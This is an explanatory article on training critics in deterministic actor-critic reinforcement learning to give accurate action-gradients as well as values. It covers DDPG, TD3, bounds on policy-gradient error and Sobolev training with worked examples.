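# Training critics for accurate action-gradients as well as accurate values

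## Why does the actor use the critic's slope and not its value?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Actor-critic methods use two neural networks: the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. In deterministic actor-critic methods, which suit problems such as moving a robot's joints or steering a vehicle, the actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which is the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimate. However, the standard algorithms train the critic only on the estimate. Training a critic for accurate action-gradients means training it on the slope too.

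### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* (a single number), and moves to the next state *s′*. For a robot arm, the state is the joint angles and velocities, and the action is the torques on the joints. The problem is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In continuous control, the action is a list of real numbers, one for each motor or joint.

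The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one, while a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$ returns a single action, $a = \pi_\theta(s)$. Here θ is the weights of the actor network, and J(θ) is the expected return of $\pi_\theta$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. The critic is a separate network, $Q_\phi(s,a)$ with weights φ, that approximates this function because it isn't known exactly.

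An agent with only a handful of actions does not need the slope, because it can compute the value of each action and choose the highest. This is not practical with continuous actions, where finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Limiting each motor to a few settings does not help much. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) points out that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. The alternative is to keep a separate actor network and improve it a little at a time.

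### How the critic learns

The true action-value obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this condition into a training signal. One observed transition from *s* to *s′* gives a TD target *y* and a TD error δ:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_\phi(s', \pi_\theta(s')), \qquad \delta = y - Q_\phi(s,a)$$

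Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 both for the present state and action and for the next, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 and the TD error is 0.9, so the update nudges the first estimate upwards:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\, \delta\, \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a)$$

where α is a small step size. The target contains the critic's own estimate at the next state, a practice that the field calls bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for the whole return, at the price of passing errors in one estimate on to others. The derivative in this update, $\nabla_\phi$, concerns the critic's weights. It has nothing to do with the action-gradient $\nabla_a Q$, the derivative with respect to the action, which appears nowhere in the critic's update.

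### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

The actor's update starts from the chain rule. In a given state the actor produces $\pi_\theta(s)$, and this action has the value $Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))$. With the function Q held fixed, a change in the actor's weights affects that value only through the action:

$$\nabla_\theta Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}$$

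Each state suggests its own direction of improvement, and the actor takes a step along the average.

The actor's update ignores two effects of changing the policy. The change alters which states the agent will visit, and it alters $Q^\pi$ itself, since $Q^\pi$ assumes that the agent follows the policy later. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) proved in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the update nonetheless follows the exact gradient of expected return, provided that the environment is smooth enough for the derivatives to exist. An earlier algorithm, NFQCA, already updated its actor in this way, and the theorem justified doing so.

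The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Write V(s) for $Q^\pi(s,\pi_\theta(s))$, the value of following the policy from state *s*. Differentiating the Bellman equation gives

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta V(s')\right]$$

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Substituting again and again leaves a discounted sum of the same product, evaluated at every state along the way, so the later consequences of a changed policy are already in the sum. The result is the deterministic policy gradient:

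$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\right]$$

The expectation is over $\rho^\pi$, the states that the policy visits, with early visits weighted more than late ones. The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)$ is the actor's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each action component with respect to each weight. It can be computed exactly because the actor is a known network. The remaining factor is the action-gradient, which has one entry per action dimension indicating whether to raise or lower that torque and by how much. The update uses the critic only through this factor.

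In the corresponding theorem for stochastic policies, the gradient is the expectation of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$, so the value weights each action that the policy might draw. Actions with high values become more likely and the others less likely. A deterministic actor has only one action per state, and it uses the slope because the value of that action alone doesn't show whether a slightly larger or smaller one would be better, while the slope does.

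Silver and colleagues also showed that the deterministic gradient is the limit of the stochastic one as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. In practice, the deterministic gradient is attractive because it needs no averaging over actions. They compared the two methods on a one-step problem whose penalty grows quadratically with the distance from a best action, in 10, 25 and 50 dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the deterministic method outperformed the stochastic one by several orders of magnitude. Its advantage was slight on three standard benchmarks with few action dimensions (mountain car, pendulum and puddle world), as one would expect if the gain comes from not having to sample a large action space.

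### An example with one action dimension

Let the true action-value in some state be $Q(a) = 5 - (a-2)^2$, so that the best action is 2. The actor has a single weight and outputs it directly, $a = \theta$, which makes its Jacobian equal to 1. At present θ = 1, and the step size is 0.1. Three critics lead to the following updates:

| Critic | Formula | Value at a = 1 | Slope at a = 1 | Next action | True value of next action |
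|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 − (a − 2)² | 4 | +2 | 1.2 | 4.36 |
| Shifted | 105 − (a − 2)² | 104 | +2 | 1.2 | 4.36 |
| Tilted | 4 − 2(a − 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.8 | 3.56 |

The shifted critic's values are all off by 100, but the actor still takes exactly the right step because the derivative of a constant is zero. The constant can even differ from state to state, as long as it does not depend on the action. The tilted critic has the correct value at the actor's current action, but its slope there moves the actor in the wrong direction.

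TD learning penalises these two critics very differently. If an estimate is too high by 100 in every state, then at γ = 0.99 the target is too high by 99, and the expected TD error is −1. Training will reduce this offset, although the offset does not harm the actor. The tilted critic, by contrast, has zero value error at action 1.

The critic's values still matter because they enter the TD target, and bootstrapping can turn an error in value into an error in slope. Suppose the critic overestimates the values in one region of the state space by a constant amount. This doesn't change the slopes within that region. But one step earlier, actions that lead to the region get inflated targets, so the slope there tilts towards those actions.

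### The training loop of DDPG and TD3

Lillicrap and colleagues combined the theorem with deep networks in an algorithm they named Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). One pass through its loop works as follows.

1. The actor computes an action for the present state, and the algorithm adds random noise to it. Without the noise a deterministic policy would rarely try anything new.
2. The agent carries out the action and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory that holds up to a million of them.
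3. The algorithm draws a random batch, typically 64 transitions. Consecutive steps resemble one another, and random draws break up the resemblance. Many of the transitions date from older versions of the policy, and learning from such data goes by the name of off-policy learning.
4. For each transition it computes the target $y = r + \gamma Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s'))$. The primes mark target networks, slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor, which keep the target from shifting with every update.
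5. The critic's weights move so as to reduce the average of $(y - Q_\phi(s,a))^2$ over the batch.
6. The actor's weights move along the batch average of $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)$, with the slope evaluated at the action that the actor would choose now, whatever action the buffer holds.
7. Each target network moves a small fraction τ of the way towards its original; DDPG used τ = 0.001.

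Step 6 differs from the theorem in two ways. It uses the approximate critic instead of the true action-value, and it averages over states in the buffer, many of which the current policy might not visit. Silver and colleagues had already proposed the second approximation for off-policy learning.

DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the agent actually obtained. The two agreed well on simple tasks such as the pendulum and less well on harder ones, where the agent could still learn competent policies. This is consistent with the example of the shifted critic, although comparing values with returns does not show whether the slopes were accurate.

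Large errors in the critic cause trouble, and one kind is systematic. The actor adjusts its actions to raise the critic's estimate, errors included, so it tends to settle on actions whose value the critic overestimates. Those inflated estimates then feed into the next targets. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured clear overestimation in DDPG on two simulated walking and hopping tasks. Their remedy, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), keeps the loop above but changes three things in it.

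TD3 trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their two estimates. It also adds a little random noise ε to the next action inside the target, which they call target policy smoothing:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\phi_i'}\big(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the algorithm clips it to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. It is meant to give neighbouring actions similar values, so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow spurious peak. The algorithm updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two updates of the critics, so that the critics can reduce their errors first. The actor follows the slope of the first critic, and the second critic affects the actor only through the targets.

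How much each change matters depends on the task. Without the twin critics, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 9,533 to 9,793. DDPG and TD3 are both still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) tested both alongside two other learning methods on control problems such as an underwater vehicle and a quadrotor drone.

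Soft actor-critic (SAC; Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) has a stochastic actor. It uses reparameterisation, which expresses the random action as a differentiable function $a = f_\theta(\epsilon; s)$ of the state and a separately drawn noise vector ε. With the noise fixed, the chain rule applies as before, so the actor's update again contains $\nabla_a Q$ multiplied by a Jacobian, along with terms that reward randomness in the policy.

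### Values in one update, slopes in the other

Steps 5 and 6 of the loop use the critic differently. The critic's loss contains only values: a reward and the estimates at the current and next states. The actor's update contains only slopes. TD3 keeps this division because its changes affect the values in the target and the timing of the updates. Target smoothing comes closest to addressing the slope, but it only discourages sharp peaks and gives no information about which direction the critic should slope.

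In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) point out that these algorithms do not use the critic's value to improve the policy or choose actions. The actor uses the slope instead, which the critic learns only implicitly. An assumption of smoothness connects the critic's update to the actor's. Silver and colleagues reasoned that a smooth critic with approximately correct values will also have approximately correct slopes. They also warned that an approximate critic may not give the actor an uphill direction, and they worked out "compatible" critics that avoid the problem under strict conditions. In an ordinary neural network, accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes.

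## Can a critic with accurate values have wrong slopes?

Yes, a critic with accurate values can have wrong slopes. The value error is the gap between the critic's curve and the true one, and the slope error is the rate at which that gap changes with the action. A gap can stay small and still change quickly. The tilted critic in the earlier example had the correct value at only one action, but even fitting the values well at every action does not guarantee correct slopes.

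### A small ripple with a large slope

Take a problem with a single state, one action dimension and the true value $Q(a) = -(a-0.5)^2$, so that the best action is 0.5. Suppose that training has produced this critic:

$$Q_\phi(a) = -(a-0.5)^2 - 0.01\,\sin(200a)$$

The sine term is a ripple of height 0.01. The critic's value error therefore never exceeds 0.01 at any action, and at a = 0 it is exactly zero. Between a = −1 and a = 1 the true value runs from −2.25 up to 0, so on an ordinary plot the two curves would be hard to tell apart. Their derivatives, however, differ a great deal:

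$$Q'(a) = 1 - 2a, \qquad Q_\phi'(a) = 1 - 2a - 2\cos(200a)$$

Differentiation multiplies the ripple's height by its frequency, so the ripple's slope reaches 0.01 × 200 = 2. At a = 0 the true slope is +1 and the critic's slope is −1, so an actor that starts there moves left, away from the optimum. With small steps, it stops almost at once at about a = −0.005, where the critic has a local peak. Sixteen more local peaks lie between 0 and 0.5, and any of them can trap an actor that takes small steps. Larger steps jump over some of the peaks, and where the actor ends up depends on where its steps land.

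Near a = 0, the critic's slope has the wrong sign over about a third of each ripple. This share approaches half closer to the optimum, because the true slope shrinks towards zero and a smaller error is enough to flip the critic's sign.

A critic can have wrong slopes even when its value error is arbitrarily small. If the error is a ripple of height A and frequency ω, the value is off by at most A and the slope by up to Aω. Dividing A by ten and multiplying ω by ten leaves the maximum slope error unchanged, and each repetition cuts the maximum value error by another factor of ten.

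Like the shifted critic in the earlier example, the critic $Q(a) + 5$ has wrong values but exact slopes. Its mean squared value error is 25, half a million times the rippled critic's 0.00005, even though the rippled critic is the one that gives the actor wrong gradients.

In practice, a critic learns from a finite set of samples rather than the true value at every action, so it can fit its data exactly and still have the wrong slopes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) illustrate this in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* by fitting two curves to a handful of points from the function $1/(25x^2+1)$. Both curves pass through every point, but their slopes at those points can differ from each other and from the true slope. Infinitely many curves would fit equally well, and Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that this mismatch remains possible however large the replay buffer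 is.

In a continuous state space, the agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the buffer normally holds one action per state. This makes the problem worse, because the critic has to use outcomes from neighbouring states, where both the state and the action were different, to estimate the effect of changing the action.

### When accurate values are enough

The ripple does its damage by bending sharply. If the error cannot bend sharply, a small value error does imply a small slope error, and an inequality named after Landau and Kolmogorov gives the exact relation. Write $e(a) = Q(a) - Q_\phi(a)$ for the error. Suppose that its size never exceeds ε and that its curvature, the second derivative, never exceeds C in size. Then at every action

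$$|e'(a)| \le \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon\, C}$$

The proof compares the error at two nearby actions, a + h and a − h. By Taylor's theorem there are points $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ between them for which

$$e(a+h) = e(a) + h\,e'(a) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,e''(\xi_1), \qquad e(a-h) = e(a) - h\,e'(a) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,e''(\xi_2)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by 2h isolates the slope:

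$$e'(a) = \frac{e(a+h) - e(a-h)}{2h} - \frac{h}{4}\big(e''(\xi_1) - e''(\xi_2)\big)$$

The first term is at most ε/h in size and the second at most hC/2. Reducing h raises the first bound and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at $h = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/C}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\varepsilon C}$.

For the rippled critic, ε = 0.01 and the curvature of the error reaches 0.01 × 200² = 400. The bound is √8, or about 2.83, and the actual slope error is 2. For a sine wave, the bound is too high by a factor of √2, whatever the height and frequency.

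Because of the square root, training must reduce the value error a hundredfold to reduce the bound on the slope error tenfold at a fixed curvature. The inequality also guarantees that the critic's slope has the right sign wherever the true slope is larger than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon C}$. In the example, the true slope at a = 0 is 1, so for the sign to be certain, the value error would have to be below 0.00125 with a curvature of 400, or the curvature below 50 with a value error of 0.01.

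With several action dimensions, the argument applies along any straight line through the action space, including the one on which the error rises fastest. The same bound therefore holds for the length of the error's gradient, with C as the largest curvature in any direction. At the edge of the allowed range, such as when a motor is at full torque, actions are available on only one side, and the same reasoning gives the weaker bound $2\sqrt{\varepsilon C}$.

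Silver and colleagues' remark that a smooth critic with roughly correct values should have roughly correct slopes is in effect an informal version of this inequality. Two of its conditions are hard to meet in deep reinforcement learning. First, the value error must be small at all actions within a distance h of the one in question, not just at the sampled ones. Second, the curvature must be bounded, and the TD loss does not limit it. Many critics, including those that Saglam and Kalogerias trained, use rectified linear units. A network of such units is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the slope jumps, so no finite C exists. The true action-value can also have kinks, for instance where a foot touches the ground.

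Saglam and Kalogerias prove a bound of the same form for slopes estimated by comparing the critic's values at randomly perturbed actions. The bound contains the value error divided by the size of the perturbation, plus a smoothness constant times that size. They consider it an open problem whether the critics of DDPG and TD3 have accurate slopes.

### From slope error to policy-gradient error

What matters for the actor in the end is the error in the whole policy gradient, and D'Oro and Jaśkowski bound it in their Proposition 3.1. Let $e(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q_\phi(s,a)$ be the critic's error, now in any state, and let $\widehat{\nabla}_\theta J$ be the policy gradient computed with the critic in place of the true action-value. Then

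$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \widehat{\nabla}_\theta J\big\| \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big\|\nabla_a e(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big\|$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the state distribution $\rho^\pi$ from the theorem, scaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The scaling brings in the factor 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. A small change in the actor's weights changes its action by at most L times as much. Such a constant L exists for a neural network as long as its weights and inputs stay within bounds.

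The proof takes four steps.

1. The deterministic policy gradient theorem gives $\nabla_\theta J$ as 1/(1 − γ) times the average of $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)$ over $d^\pi$, with the slope taken at the policy's own action. The approximate gradient is the same expression with $Q_\phi$ instead of $Q^\pi$.
2. The two expressions share their states and their Jacobian, so their difference is 1/(1 − γ) times the average of $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a e(s,a)$.
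3. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and the length of a matrix times a vector is at most the norm of the matrix times the length of the vector. The difference is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average of $\|\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\|\,\|\nabla_a e(s,a)\|$.
4. The norm of the Jacobian is at most L in every state. Moving L outside the average gives the result.

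The bound does not include the value error. D'Oro and Jaśkowski conclude that training should reduce the slope error, and they designed their algorithm, MAGE, to do this.

The ripple example attains the bound when we treat it as a one-step problem (γ = 0) with an actor that outputs its single weight (so L = 1). At a = 0 the bound is 2, and the two gradients, +1 and −1, differ by 2. For the critic that is wrong by 5 everywhere, the bound is zero.

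The factor 1/(1 − γ) equals 100 at γ = 0.99, but the true gradient contains the same factor, so a longer horizon does not by itself increase the error relative to the gradient.

Together, the proposition and the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality show that accurate values give an accurate policy gradient when the curvature of the value error is bounded. If the value error is at most ε around the policy's actions and its curvature is at most C, the policy-gradient error is at most $L\sqrt{2\varepsilon C}/(1-\gamma)$.

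The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because steps 3 and 4 discard information. Suppose a robot has two joints and its actor has a single weight θ that sets both torques, so $\pi_\theta = (\theta, \theta)$. If the critic's slope is too high by 3 for the first joint and too low by 3 for the second, the two errors cancel when the Jacobian adds them. The actor's update is then exactly right, although the bound allows an error of 6/(1 − γ). Errors can also cancel across states, when the slope is too high in some and too low in others and the same weights govern the action in all of them. Silver and colleagues' compatible critics rely on such cancellation, since their slopes may be wrong only by errors that average to zero once multiplied by the actor's Jacobian.

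In other respects the bound covers less than a practical algorithm would need. It applies to states that the current policy visits, so it leaves out the error from averaging over the replay buffer instead. It also covers slopes only at the policy's current actions. Slopes elsewhere don't affect the current step, but they will matter once the actor has moved. Finally, it bounds the error in one gradient step but doesn't show how much slope errors reduce returns.

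*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) extends the result to environments with randomness, where both the return that follows an action and the slope of that return are random. It replaces the slope error with the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of slopes and the critic's, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This justifies Debes and Tuytelaars's method, which trains the critic on the whole distribution, but it does not tighten the original bound. The policy gradient depends only on the average slope, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions can be large even when their averages are the same.

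### Measured slope errors

A trained network is unlikely to contain a neat sine wave, so the ripple example shows only that a critic with accurate values can have wrong slopes. Measuring how wrong slopes are in practice requires a problem where the true slope is known.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski used Pendulum-v0, a standard task in which a single torque swings up a pendulum. They gave the actor random weights and froze it, so that the true action-value stayed the same while the critic learned. One critic trained with MAGE and another with the ordinary TD loss, both built on TD3. Both learned from transitions generated by an exact, differentiable copy of the pendulum's equations, which kept the errors of a learned model out of the comparison. Every ten steps D'Oro and Jaśkowski ran ten trajectories with the frozen actor. At each time step they obtained the true slope by differentiating the discounted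 rewards of the rest of the trajectory with respect to the action, and they scored the critic by

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\big|\nabla_a Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - \nabla_a Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big|$$

where H is the number of steps in the trajectory. Over four runs the MAGE critic's slopes became steadily more accurate. The TD-trained critic failed to predict the true slope at all. D'Oro and Jaśkowski take this as evidence against the common assumption that reducing the TD error also reduces the error of the slopes. They found it surprising that standard algorithms nevertheless learn reasonably good policies.

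The test was a hard one for the TD loss. According to the paper's pseudocode, the critic trains on imagined transitions that start from the policy's own action in each state. Because the actor is frozen, the training data contain only one action per state and don't directly show what a slightly different torque would do. An ordinary TD3 critic learns from noisy actions and from those of older policies, so its slopes could well be better. The score also measures the absolute size of the error and ignores its sign, so it doesn't show how often an actor would have moved the wrong way. The experiment covers only one task, with one action dimension.

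*First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) reports a more recent measurement at the opposite extreme, with data that cover every action evenly. In its test problem, the state and the action are both numbers between −1 and 1. The action becomes the next state, the reward is $0.2a - (a-s)^2$, and γ is 0.9. The optimal action-value and its slope can be calculated exactly. Schramm and colleagues drew states and actions uniformly and trained two kinds of critic on values alone, one a quadratic formula with six parameters and the other a neural network with three layers of 128 units. The table gives the mean squared errors over five random seeds.

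| Critic trained on values only | Value error | Slope error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 0.041 | 0.193 | 0.038 |
| Neural network | 0.045 | 0.433 | 0.017 |

The two critics have nearly the same value error, but the network's squared slope error is more than twice as large. The Landau–Kolmogorov argument gives reason to expect this, since a quadratic has constant curvature while a network's curvature can vary freely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the network's results varied widely between seeds. The network's typical slope error is about 0.66 (the square root of 0.433), which is modest compared with the range of slopes in this problem, where the slope of the immediate reward alone ranges from −3.8 to 4.2. Some of the error may also come from unfinished training, as Schramm and colleagues plot their critics after only 200 and 400 steps.

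In the last column of the table, the network has the better policy despite its worse slopes. This experiment has no actor. The policy picks the action with the highest critic value, so it never uses the slope. The column therefore doesn't show how well an actor would have done with either critic.

Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, studied a case in which the true value is not smooth. Their toy environment has one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action lies within a narrow interval around 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They trained a critic with DDPG and plotted its values and the size of its slope across all actions. The values varied irregularly and the slopes were noisy, so the direction an actor moved would depend heavily on where it started. They show this visually and report no numerical slope error for it.

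The example also shows that accurate slopes are not always enough to train an actor. The true value in this environment is flat except at the two edges of the rewarded interval, where it jumps and has no slope. A critic with perfect slopes would give a slope of zero at nearly every action, and an actor that started at a = 0 would never move. Na and Lee's remedy, Soft-DPG, replaces the true value with a smoothed version whose slope is defined at every action.

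## How can a network be trained on derivatives as well as values?

The TD loss can leave the critic's slopes wrong because it contains no derivative of the critic with respect to the action. A derivative term is easiest to understand in ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns to copy a function whose exact values and derivatives are available. A reinforcement-learning critic has no true derivatives to copy, so its slope targets must come from elsewhere. The standard method in the supervised case is Sobolev training, which Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues named and tested in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017). It is named after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

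### The Sobolev loss

Let *f* be the function to copy, $m_w$ a network with weights *w*, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the training inputs. With squared errors and first derivatives only, the loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(m_w(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x m_w(x_i)-\nabla_x f(x_i)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The number λ sets how much the derivatives count, and λ = 0 gives ordinary regression. For a critic, the relevant derivative is with respect to the action, so the second term would penalise errors in the action-gradient. The general loss adds a similar term for each higher derivative.

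Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work in reinforcement learning had already matched a critic's derivatives to targets, using small networks of sigmoid units. They contributed theory and experiments for modern deep networks, especially those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs).

### One training step

Kichler, Afghan and Naumann (2023), in *Towards Sobolev Pruning*, set out the training iteration. For a single input it runs as follows.

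1. The network computes its output $m_w(x)$ in the usual forward pass.
2. Backpropagation, continued all the way down to the input, gives the derivative $\nabla_x m_w(x)$. The software keeps a record of this calculation because step 4 has to differentiate it.
3. The loss adds the squared gap between the output and the target value to λ times the squared gap between the two derivatives.
4. Another round of backpropagation differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, working backwards through both step 2 and step 1.
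5. The optimiser changes the weights.

Step 4 is double backpropagation. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the name in the early 1990s for a related purpose. They penalised the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the input, so that small changes to the input would have little effect on the loss. Sobolev training uses the same calculation, but pushes the derivative towards a target instead of zero.

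A network with one hidden unit shows what the second differentiation involves. Let $m(x) = c\,\sigma(wx)$, where σ is the tanh function and both weights, *c* and *w*, start at 1. At the training input x = 1 the target value is 0.762 and the target slope is 0.6. The output is tanh(1) = 0.762, so the value error is zero and ordinary regression would leave the weights alone. The slope is $m'(x) = c\,w\,\sigma'(wx) = 0.420$, which is too low by 0.18. To correct it, the update needs the derivative of the slope with respect to each weight:

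$$\frac{\partial m'}{\partial c} = w\,\sigma'(wx) = 0.420, \qquad \frac{\partial m'}{\partial w} = c\,\sigma'(wx) + c\,w\,x\,\sigma''(wx) = 0.420 - 0.640 = -0.220$$

With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, *c* rises to 1.015 and *w* falls to 0.992. The slope increases from 0.420 to 0.428. The output also rises, from 0.762 to 0.770, and the value term starts to lower it again at the next step. Both errors are zero at about *c* = 1.40 and *w* = 0.61. Without the second derivative σ″, the update would have raised *w* instead of lowering it.

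Double backpropagation does not require the full matrix of second derivatives. Backpropagating to get the gradient of a single number takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed for the number itself, however many inputs there are. The second round multiplies the computation by another such constant. Each further order of derivative needs another round, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) lists the longer training time as a drawback of the method.

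Networks with many outputs are more expensive. If there are *k* outputs, the derivative is a Jacobian with *k* rows, and each row takes its own backward pass. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random vector *v* of length 1 at each step and comparing only the derivatives of the single number $\langle v, m_w(x)\rangle$ with those of $\langle v, f(x)\rangle$. If *E* is the matrix of errors in the Jacobian, then

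$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|E^{\top}v\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\|E\|_F^2$$

where $\|E\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. On average, therefore, the projected loss is the full loss divided by *k*, at the cost of one backward pass. A critic has a single output and does not need the trick for its slope, but the same device helps with second derivatives. Kichler and colleagues suggest choosing the directions with care instead of at random, for example those along which the gradient data vary most.

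### Two points, with and without slopes

Suppose the true function is $f(a) = 4a(1-a)$, which peaks at a = 0.5, and the data consist of two points, a = 0 and a = 1, where the value is 0. The model is a cubic, $p(a) = c_0 + c_1a + c_2a^2 + c_3a^3$.

The values alone give two equations for four unknowns, $c_0 = 0$ and $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 0$. The true function satisfies both, but so do the flat line $p(a) = 0$ and the true function's mirror image, $4a^2 - 4a$, which has a valley where the true function has its peak. The slopes at the two points, +4 and −4, add the equations $c_1 = 4$ and $c_1 + 2c_2 + 3c_3 = -4$. The only solution to all four equations is $c_0 = 0$, $c_1 = 4$, $c_2 = -4$ and $c_3 = 0$, which is the true function.

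More generally, a polynomial of degree *n* has n + 1 coefficients, so determining it takes n + 1 values, or half as many points (rounded up) if each comes with its slope. Czarnecki and colleagues give the number of points as n/2 rounded up, which is one too few when *n* is even. They also consider the bell curve of a normal distribution, which is determined by its value and slope at a single point. Two values may not be enough. For example, the curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has the same values at 0 and 3 as the curve with mean 2.847 and standard deviation 1.641.

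Training on gradients reduces the amount of data needed by more as the number of dimensions grows. In *d* dimensions a gradient contains *d* numbers, so one value and one gradient determine a linear function that would otherwise take *d* + 1 values. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but its pieces share weights and their boundaries move during training, so Czarnecki and colleagues offer the factor of *d* + 1 only as an intuition for why such networks should need less data. Gradients would be particularly useful for a critic because they describe how nearby actions would have changed the value, and the replay buffer rarely contains data on those actions.

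### The 2017 experiments

Czarnecki and colleagues began with regression on seven two-dimensional functions used as optimisation benchmarks. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs on 20, 100 or 10,000 random points and measured the squared value error on 10,000 new points. Sobolev training lowered the error by orders of magnitude on six of the seven functions. The advantage was greatest with little data but remained at 10,000 points.

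The exception was Ackley's function, on which ordinary regression did better when points were sparse. The paper included this function as a likely weak point for Sobolev training because cosine terms cover its surface with bumps, and the slope on the side of one bump is a poor guide to the surface beyond it. Sobolev training did better once there was enough data. Part of its general advantage is that a point with its gradient supplies three numbers instead of one. The paper reports numerical errors only for the values and shows the slopes only as plots.

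The second experiment was policy distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. The large networks were agents trained to play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The small network had two convolutional layers instead of three and learned from varying fractions of 100,000 recorded frames. Its loss combined the disagreement between the two networks' action probabilities with the mismatch between their derivatives with respect to the screen image, computed along random projections. With the derivative term, the small networks agreed more closely with the large ones on unseen episodes, especially when training data were scarce. The difference was small on Pong, where the policy is close to uniform while the ball is far away. The experiment compared the networks' agreement, not their game scores.

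The last experiment, on synthetic gradients, is closest to the actor-critic setting because its aim is an accurate derivative. The lower layers of a deep network normally can't be updated until backpropagation has passed through the upper layers. A synthetic-gradient module predicts the gradient they would receive, so they can be updated immediately. Czarnecki and colleagues built the module as a predictor of the network's loss and differentiated it with respect to the lower layers' output, much as a critic is differentiated to train an actor. They trained such modules on the true gradient only, on the true loss only (as an ordinary critic is trained), or on both, and compared them with an older design that outputs the gradient directly. The table gives the accuracy of image classifiers split into four parts by three modules. For ImageNet, it gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose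 correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Module and its training signal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, top-1 | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient output, gradient only | 79.2% | – | – |
| Loss predictor, gradient only | 88.5% | 28.3% | 52.9% |
| Loss predictor, loss only | 93.2% | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Loss predictor, loss and gradient | 93.5% | 66.5% | 87.4% |

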